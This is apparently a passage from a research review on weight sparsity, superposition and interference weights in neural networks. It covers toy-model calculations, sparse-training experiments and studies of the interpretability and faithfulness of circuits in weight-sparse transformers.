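Up to a width of 181, the sparse networks improved almost as much as the dense ones, even though the dense network at that width had nearly eight times as many weights. At a width of 256, the sparse network did slightly worse than at 181. Golubeva and colleagues observed that accuracy on new images and accuracy on the training images began to fall at about the same width, which suggests that very sparse networks are hard to train.

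These experiments did not measure interference, and some of their results suggest a different explanation. When Golubeva and colleagues widened networks with one hidden layer and 3,970 weights from 5 neurons to 80 or 160, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits rose from about 90% to 96.3%. Networks without a ReLU also improved, from about 90% to 92.7%. Part of this gain may arise because five linear neurons can pass only five independent values to the ten outputs. But the best linear network had 40 neurons, so this limit can't explain all of it.

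Their proposed explanation involves the kernel, a function that describes how similarly a network treats two inputs. In theory, networks behave more simply as their width approaches infinity. Widening a network brings its kernel closer to the infinite-width kernel, but having too few connections per neuron moves it away. For a fixed number of weights, the best fraction of connections to keep is approximately √(w/4d), where d is the number of inputs and w is the width of the dense network with the same number of weights. With 784 inputs and a dense width of 8, this is about 5%, or a sparse width of about 160. In their experiments, the width that brought the kernel closest to the infinite-width kernel was near the width with the best accuracy.

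Kong and colleagues' measurements make interference a plausible cause of the gain from widening, but they don't rule out this other explanation. Both explanations predict that widening helps narrow networks most. Because capacity and accuracy both depend on width, the correlation that Kong and colleagues found between them is weak evidence about the cause.

*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared larger sparse networks with dense ones that had the same number of parameters, training both to control simulated bodies. The advantage of the sparse networks grew with size. *DUNE* (2026) splits the polysemantic neurons of trained networks into sub-neurons, one for each concept that a neuron responds to. An input that matters mainly to some of the concepts goes only to their sub-neurons, while an input that matters to all of them goes to every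 sub-neuron with a share of the original weight. This method aims to make neurons easier to interpret without changing the network's behaviour. It doesn't hold the number of connections fixed, so it can't isolate the effect of widening.

### Removing connections without adding neurons

There is good evidence that spreading the same number of connections over more neurons helps when a layer is very narrow for its task. It raises accuracy, and in the Boolean task it also reduces measured interference. However, Kong and colleagues always added neurons when they reduced the number of connections per neuron, so their experiments can't show that limiting connections without adding neurons would have the same effect.

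Their CIFAR-100 results even suggest the opposite. The network made by splitting 8 neurons, which produces 16 or 32 depending on α, reached 65.9% accuracy, while dense layers with 16 and 32 neurons reached 69.7% and 76.4%. The network with fewer connections was less accurate than the dense one of the same width, here and at every other size where this comparison is possible.

Removing connections doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the experiments of Golubeva and colleagues, the sparse network of width 90 was 0.45 points more accurate than the dense one, with about half as many weights. In the Boolean task with a trainable input layer, split networks with 28 and 32 neurons were slightly more accurate than dense networks of the same width when α was 2. These results are about accuracy, not interference.

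According to the collision formula, removing connections without adding neurons would reduce collisions more than spreading the same connections over more neurons. If each of the original r neurons kept a random 1/α of its inputs, collisions would fall by a factor of α^(2k) instead of α^(2k−1), or 256 instead of 128 for α = 2 and k = 4. But the chance that some neuron covers a given clause would also fall, from 56% to 34% in the example with eight original neurons. Removing every connection would eliminate collisions, but the network could no longer do the task.

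The choice of connections matters more here than in a wider layer. Eight neurons can solve the eight-clause task perfectly with four inputs each, so limiting connections without widening the layer could help if it kept exactly the right ones. If each neuron kept four inputs at random, the chance that any neuron covered a given clause would be about 0.02%.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, tested limiting connections at a fixed width on the same kind of task. They trained a dense network, kept the largest 25% of its first-layer weights, reset these to their initial values and trained again. In one example run, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.3%. Removing the other 75% from the trained network without retraining reduced accuracy to 72.5%.

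Clauses still competed for neurons in these networks. During dense training, a neuron was more likely to lose an emerging response to a clause if it already responded to many others. In the example run, one neuron in the sparse network would have responded to four clauses, but retraining moved one of those responses to another neuron. The first neuron still responded to three clauses, so it remained polysemantic even though the limit had removed three quarters of the first-layer weights.

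## Do sparse weights remove unwanted links between features?

A neuron that responds to several features sends the same signal whichever of them is active. It therefore links each feature to everything the neuron affects, even where the link isn't useful.

The virtual weight between two features is the strength of the connection between them, added up over all the neurons they share. Suppose one layer stores feature j in the direction uⱼ, the next layer stores feature i in the direction vᵢ, and W is the weight matrix between the layers. If we set aside any nonlinearity, the virtual weight from j to i is

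vᵢᵀWuⱼ

An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists because of superposition and does nothing useful.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes how unwanted links between features arise and calls the effect weight superposition. To link feature A in the first layer to feature P in the second, training can add the matrix v_P u_Aᵀ to W. This also adds a virtual weight of (u_A · u_B) × (v_P · v_Q) between any other pair, such as B and Q. Suppose each layer stores five features as a pentagon. If both inner products are 0.31, the added weight is 0.10. If both are −0.81, it is 0.65, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A ReLU can block negative interference, but not this positive link. The interference is constructive if the network needs a link from B to Q anyway.

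### Two definitions

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treated the original toy model as a network that copies its inputs. Each feature then needs only a link to its own output, and all other links are unwanted. They proposed two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have without superposition. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing only that weight doesn't raise the loss.

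The earlier pentagon without a bias shows how the definitions differ. The figures are for one active feature with value 1, and a loss of 1 means that the network drops the feature entirely:

| Link from a feature to | Virtual weight | Difference from ideal | Change in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own output | 0.84 | −0.16 | +0.97 |
| each neighbour's output | 0.26 | +0.26 | −0.07 |
| each of the other two outputs | −0.68 | −0.68 | 0 |

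The definitions differ most on the −0.68 links. These links are far from their ideal value of zero, but when only one feature is active, removing them doesn't change the output because the output ReLU already sets negative values to zero. When several features are active, the same links can suppress a correct output, so the result under the second definition depends on which inputs the network receives.

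### Unwanted links in toy models

In their first experiment, Olah and colleagues trained a network to copy 100 features through 20 hidden units, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. Only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights are useful. If every column has length one, the Welch bound implies that the squares of the unwanted weights add up to at least 400, four times the total for the useful ones. Each unwanted weight is still fairly small, at about 0.2.

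They also trained a second copy from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the unwanted weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

It is harder to tell the two kinds apart when they overlap in size. Anthropic researchers had seen this in a one-layer language model, for a feature that detects base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits). To reproduce it, Olah and colleagues trained a network with 128 features and 16 hidden units to compute

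y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1)

The matrix A has eight blocks of 16 features each. Within each block, about 10% of the entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, and all other entries are zero. The task therefore needs an average of about 205 of the 16,384 possible links. In the trained network, the useful and useless virtual weights overlapped strongly in size, so ignoring the small ones would not isolate the useful ones. Some overlap was inevitable because many of the ideal weights are small.

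Olah and colleagues call the note very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all its claims. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the harder experiment and got consistent results only after they froze the first weight matrix. They then trained a method to rank the virtual weights by importance. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so some of the unwanted links were harmful.

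However, a network with 16 hidden units can't necessarily drop those links, because its matrix of virtual weights has rank at most 16, and setting chosen entries to zero usually raises the rank. The improved network would then need more neurons.

### Unwanted links in a language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Each part of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream, a shared list of numbers called channels. This model had 256 channels and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words).

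The direct path from input tokens to output tokens shows why interference is hard to avoid. It has about 16.8 million virtual weights (4,096 × 4,096), but only about 2.1 million trained weights produce them, so training can't set each virtual weight separately. The path's inputs and outputs are tokens, so there is also no doubt about whether the researchers found the right features.

For the rest of the model, Turner and colleagues described the neurons' combined output in terms of 4,096 learned features. Including attention, the model had 331 million virtual weights. They measured each weight's effectiveness, an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions. For samples of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, or how much removing a weight raises the loss.

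The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" was an interference weight. It favoured "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data, so the weight could only make predictions worse. It did little damage because other paths through the model strongly counteracted this prediction. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

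The wider results were similar. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Most virtual weights have little effect on the model. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

But the remaining weights were far from sparse. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and about 40% were harmful. That is close to the split chance would produce, so many of the helpful weights may be interference that happens to help slightly. In total, though, the helpful weights lowered the loss by about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model.

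Some links between features may also be useful because the features tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that a network can arrange correlated features so that each helps reconstruct the others. Weight decay favours such arrangements when a layer is very narrow. Counting every nonzero link as interference would therefore exaggerate the problem.

### How many links can sparse connections make?

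Suppose each of n neurons reads f features and writes to g features. Each neuron can link at most f × g pairs, so the layer can link at most

n × f × g

pairs of features. With 1,000 neurons and f = g = 10, this is 100,000 pairs. If there are 5,000 features on each side, there are 25 million possible pairs, so the layer can link at most 0.4% of them. This limit holds for any weights, biases and activation function.

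The limit applies to the number of links and not to their strength. The following figures are for layers that copy 5,000 features, with columns of length one and the same weights for reading and writing. In the sparse layers, no two features share more than one neuron:

| Layer | Neurons | Features read per neuron | Most pairs it could link | Unwanted links per feature | Typical strength | Total squared strength per feature |
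|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 4,999 | 0.03 | 5.0 |
| Sparse | 1,000 | 10 | 0.4% | 18 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Sparser, same width | 1,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Sparser, twice as wide | 2,000 | 5 | 0.2% | 8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The first sparse layer has over 99% fewer unwanted links than the dense layer, but their total squared strength is only a tenth lower. Halving the fan-in again at the same width leaves four unwanted links per feature, each as strong as the useful one. Doubling the width as well keeps the number of connections the same as in the first sparse layer and reduces the total squared strength of the unwanted links by more than half.

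For a researcher trying to understand the network, 18 possible links are much easier to check than 4,999. However, a link's strength is a less reliable sign of whether it is useful in the sparse layer. Nearly all of the dense layer's unwanted links are below 0.2, so they are easy to distinguish from a useful link of strength 1. In the sparse layer, unwanted links are half as strong as the useful link. The dense layer loses this advantage if the useful links vary in strength, as they did in the 128-feature model.

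The limit also applies only to direct links. In the first sparse layer, each feature affects two neurons, which together write to at most 20 features. After a second such layer, a feature could affect up to 400 others, and after a third, all 5,000.

### When sparse weights still make dense links

The count above is based on connections between features, which can far outnumber the physical connections when each feature is a direction spread over many neurons or channels.

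Suppose 5,000 features are stored in random dense directions across 1,000 channels, and each of 1,000 neurons copies a single channel to the next layer. The layer has only 2,000 connections. If we again ignore the ReLU, the virtual weights are the inner products between the features' directions. Each feature therefore has about 5,000 unwanted links, as in the dense layer in the table, even though no neuron has more than one input.

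The problem can remain even when each feature is spread over far fewer channels. Suppose each feature occupies 10 of the 1,000 channels, and each channel carries 50 features. A neuron that reads three channels and writes to three may then link 150 features to 150 others. A thousand such neurons have 22.5 million paths between features. These could link 90% of all pairs if no two paths linked the same pair, or about 59% if the paths fell at random. If each channel instead held one feature, the same weights could link at most 0.9% of the pairs.

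Weight sparsity is different from circuit sparsity, which means that most features have no link to most other features. Activation sparsity guarantees neither, since features that are rarely active can still have links to all the others. Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity if the features are the network's own neurons and channels. Even then, weight sparsity may not rule out interference weights.

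That conclusion assumes most of what it is meant to show. If every feature has its own neuron or channel, there is no superposition, so even a dense network would have no interference weights. It might still have useless connections, but training could remove each of them without affecting the rest. Sparse weights can therefore prevent interference weights only if they lead training to give features their own neurons and channels.

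Gao and colleagues designed their method to encourage this, but the method doesn't guarantee it, partly because they did not force the residual stream to be sparse. A more direct approach is to limit the virtual weights themselves. Turner and colleagues describe work that does this while learning the features, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

### Do the remaining connections have clear roles?

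A neuron or channel can look like a single feature without being one. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small weight-sparse language models and extracted the parts needed for simple tasks by switching off everything else. One unit had negative values on female names in the extracted circuit but positive values on male names in the full model. The unit's apparent meaning therefore depended on inputs that the extraction had removed. Drori attributes this to the extraction method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

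Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by testing single weights in the full model. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the current token is a digit". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

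To count as reliable, a rule had to keep working across ten new samples of text. The share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule was:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of weights with a reliable rule was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different input weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

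These results suggest that sparse training gives more connections a clear role, but most of the remaining weights had no reliable rule. Some of those weights may be interference. Others may have roles that the rules couldn't express, since the rules could only describe nearby tokens and not, for example, whether a passage is about a person. Even a reliable rule only describes when a weight matters, not whether it links just one pair of features.

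## Do weight-sparse language models behave as the toy models predict?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with far fewer connections than usual on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A similar rule limited how many activations could be nonzero on any one input.

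The procedure also leaves every neuron with at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons stop responding to anything. In the earlier estimates, superposition disappeared at a fan-in of one when a single feature was active at a time, and at about five when ten features out of 10,000 were active and the readout had to be reliable. A minimum of four lies between these figures, so the toy models predict that the sparsest networks will have little superposition, but not necessarily none.

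### Smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that can do the task by itself. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

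The search switches nodes off by freezing them at their average value over the training text. It looks for the fewest nodes that keep the loss on the task at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, so the remaining nodes were not enough to perform it.

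The toy models predict smaller circuits but also show that circuit size is a poor measure of superposition. In the earlier estimates for random codes, reducing the fan-in from 10,000 to 1,000 makes the circuit for any one feature ten times smaller without changing the number of features per neuron.

Experiments on image models also suggest that circuit size and superposition can change separately. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines vision transformers that had many of their weights removed after training. Their circuits were generally slightly larger than those of the dense models, but at up to 70% sparsity, probes found no sign that information about image classes had spread over more units. Training a network with few connections may therefore have a different effect from removing connections afterwards.

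The result also depends on how researchers define a circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to choose steps in short logical proofs. The circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one had little in common when they compared groups of connections. The overlap was high for the ten highest-ranked attention heads, but it fell sharply once they broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

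The 16-fold difference doesn't isolate the effect of fewer connections either. A sparse model generally needs more neurons to match a dense model's loss, and Gao and colleagues describe their method as training networks with many more neurons and far fewer connections per neuron. So the comparison is closer to widening a network with a fixed number of connections than to limiting connections at a fixed width.

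### Sparser weights and wider models

When Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser at a fixed total size, circuits became smaller but the models became less capable. This loss of capability is a limit at fixed width, and it fits the earlier counting argument. Circuits can shrink while neurons still share features, so we can't tell from the smaller circuits which of the two hypotheses is correct.

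When Gao and colleagues widened the models without changing the number of nonzero weights, the loss fell and the circuits got smaller. This agrees with what Kong and colleagues found in much smaller networks. It also fits the toy codes, in which the same number of connections causes less interference when spread over more neurons.

Part of the gain in capability could instead come from a wider network having more places to put each connection, which lets the positions of its connections hold more information. Gao and colleagues note this in general terms, and the size of the effect can be estimated. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11.4 bits. Doubling the width while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowers the fraction to about 1 in 4,000 and raises the number of bits to 13.4. If the value of each nonzero weight adds four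 bits, the wider network can hold about 13% more information in total.

It is unclear how far these improvements continue. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability.

### Closing a string

The clearest circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who later studied the same circuit, report that an early layer contains one neuron for double quotes and one for single quotes. The layer writes to two residual channels. One is positive after either kind of opening quote, and the other is positive after a double quote and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first channel to find the opening quote and the second to copy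 its type.

If x₁ stands for a double quote and x₂ for a single quote, the two channels hold roughly x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. This is the rotated pair from the toy model, in which two features share two neurons without superposition. A limit on connections doesn't favour a separate channel for each kind of quote here, because both arrangements use six connections. If both neurons write to both channels, there are four connections into the channels and two out. With a separate channel for each quote, there would be two in and four out, because the attention head uses both the sum and the difference.

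The attention head then writes to a channel that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that this pattern holds across the training text and describe the channel as surprisingly monosemantic. The channel also resembles an opposite pair from the toy model, in which two features share a channel with opposite signs. The two features don't interfere here because a position in the text is not normally inside both kinds of string. This is superposition if we count them as two features, but not if we count them as one feature with three possible values.

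The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a researcher could find such a circuit by following its connections, without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An opening bracket activates three residual channels. An attention head combines these into one signal and averages it over the preceding text. This average indicates how deeply the lists are nested. Another attention head predicts a double bracket if the average exceeds a threshold.

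A simplified drawing of the circuit has only seven nodes and four edges. But 283 edges connect the circuit's six channels to the rest of the network, about 47 per channel, compared with about 10 per component in the string circuit. The drawing also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

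The opening bracket is spread over three channels, consistent with the small spreads that worked best in the toy models at low fan-in. The many other edges suggest that the channels may also serve other purposes, but they don't measure how many features the channels carry. The two circuits also come from different models, so the contrast between them is not due to the task alone.

Gao and colleagues tested one possible case of superposition directly. Two attention layers write to the channel that holds the nesting depth, and their signals could have represented different features. Replacing the second layer's signal with a scaled copy of the first layer's raised the loss on ordinary training text by only 0.0007, while replacing it with zero raised the loss by 0.004. The second layer therefore mostly repeats the first layer's signal.

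### What remains polysemantic

Some nodes in these circuits respond to a single concept throughout the training text, but others don't. In the more complex tasks, a concept often involves several nodes that are also used for other concepts, although less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be advantageous, or that the models may be too narrow.

The toy models support the first explanation. In the earlier table of fan-in limits, a layer whose neurons could each connect to eight features did best when it stored four features per neuron, with two connections per feature. A network with a low but not minimal fan-in can therefore benefit when small groups of neurons share features.

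The second explanation follows from the number of neurons. Gao and colleagues compare their models with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations using a much larger set of learned features. Sparse autoencoders often have millions of features, while the weight-sparse models have only thousands of channels. If a model with 2,048 channels had to represent a million features, it would have about 490 features per channel, however few connections it had. A model trained only on Python code probably needs far fewer features, but no one knows how many.

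Widening the models further could help distinguish the two explanations. If features still shared neurons when there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, a lack of width could not be the reason. Newgas's dense networks remained polysemantic even with that many neurons, but they had no limit on connections.

### The role of activation sparsity

The sparse models also have sparse activations, which can make neurons interpretable without any limit on connections. The model in *Sparse Transformer* has dense weights, but only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. To test its neurons, a language model wrote a description of each one from the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to predict which of 20 other passages would activate the neuron:

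| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Dense, same loss | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width | 66.7% |
| Sparse activations | 86.6% |

Circuits in this model were also small. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to a particular next token, and the median was 12 neurons. Small circuits and interpretable neurons are therefore not specific to networks with few connections.

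*Sparse Transformer* limits activity to 1 neuron in 1,024, which is much stricter than the 1 in 4 that Gao and colleagues used. Still, they found that some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and interpretability, and that too much made it worse. They also found that sparser weights led to sparser activity in the residual stream, which they did not limit directly. Fewer connections may therefore improve interpretability partly by making activations sparser.

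Another of their observations fits the toy models more closely. With sparser weights, they could allow more activations before the features became polysemantic. In the earlier random codes, each neuron receives input from kf/m active features. If the fan-in f is halved, the number of active features k can double without changing this number.

### Using only some weights on each input

Gao and colleagues suggest extending this idea from activations to weights. They propose that a mixture-of-experts model could have more nonzero weights in total without computing in superposition, because each input would use only some of the model's blocks of neurons, called experts.

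Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons must handle 8,000 features, or eight per neuron. If eight experts with 1,000 neurons each divide the features equally, every feature can have its own neuron. The layer then has eight times as many neurons and weights, but each input still uses only 1,000 neurons.

This works only if the features that an input needs are all in the same expert. If every kind of input needs 200 of the features, each expert must have its own copy of them. Each expert then handles 200 common features and 975 others, which is about 1.2 features per neuron. Expert sparsity would therefore reduce superposition most when features fall into groups that rarely occur together.

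Models with dense weights provide some evidence for this idea. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are significantly less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary dense models. However, each expert receives only certain kinds of text, so its neurons could respond to fewer concepts simply because they encounter fewer. A proper test would need to vary the number of experts and the number of connections separately.

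### Are the circuits faithful?

A circuit is faithful if it works the same way as the corresponding part of the full model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori repeated the main experiment with small models trained on stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks. On a third task, which involved question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

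Drori then tested whether the extraction method could find circuits for behaviour that the model didn't have. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability of about 95%. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Finding a small circuit that performs well therefore doesn't show that the full model uses it.

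Other circuits did a real task differently from the full model. In one case, an attention head in the full model focused on a person's name. In the extracted circuit, the same head gave equal attention to every word and relied on channels that responded only to names.

Circuits could also fail on new inputs. One task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun must match the first name. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun whose gender was opposite to the second name's. Of 100 attempts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these circuits used this wrong rule. They failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of such sentences.

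These problems matter for superposition because extraction can hide interference. Suppose two features share a neuron. If the method freezes every node that carries the second feature, the neuron responds only to the first and appears monosemantic. In the full model, the second feature still varies and can interfere with the first.

A commenter on the post, apparently from the original team, praised the evidence that nodes behaved differently after extraction, but was surprised that Drori had set unwanted nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their average values. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, while the original team had generally found that freezing gave smaller ones. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task.

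Another commenter proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary switches off whichever set of nodes outside the circuit raises the loss most. This would also be a better test for superposition, because features outside the circuit could still interfere with it.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest standards of faithfulness. Their best evidence of faithfulness comes from predictions about the full model. The bracket circuit averages its signal over the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would weaken the signal and cause errors. The full model made these errors, and so did dense models of similar capability. The extracted mechanism therefore seems to match what the model does, at least for this circuit.

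### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the extraction problem by testing individual weights in full models. The rates given earlier count only weights whose rules kept working across ten new samples of text. More weights passed when their rules had to work on just one new sample:

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample |
|---|---|
| Sparse, code | 35.3% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% |
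| Dense, stories | 9.0% |
| Dense, general text | 5.0% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the study, gives these single-sample figures. On this easier test, the sparse story model's rate is only about twice the dense model's, so sparse weights have a larger advantage on the stricter test.

The choice of language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models. The scores were also more stable in the sparse models, where 85–90% of the variation between weights persisted across samples, compared with 47% in the dense model trained on general text.

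The number of connections alone may not explain the difference between the two story models. In Drori's experiments, the dense model had 128 residual channels and the sparse model with about 98% zero weights had 1,024. The dense model's weights also tended to have smaller individual effects, which makes it harder to find a reliable rule for them.

One neuron in the sparse story model responds to speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered", and it has only 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 weights with the strongest effects. Six increase the neuron's activity on speech verbs, and three reduce it on words such as "thought" and "believed".

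The authors suggest that the network would otherwise represent these two groups of verbs similarly. If so, the three negative weights reduce interference, much as the inhibitory connections did in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network. A tighter limit on fan-in would leave fewer connections for such corrections.
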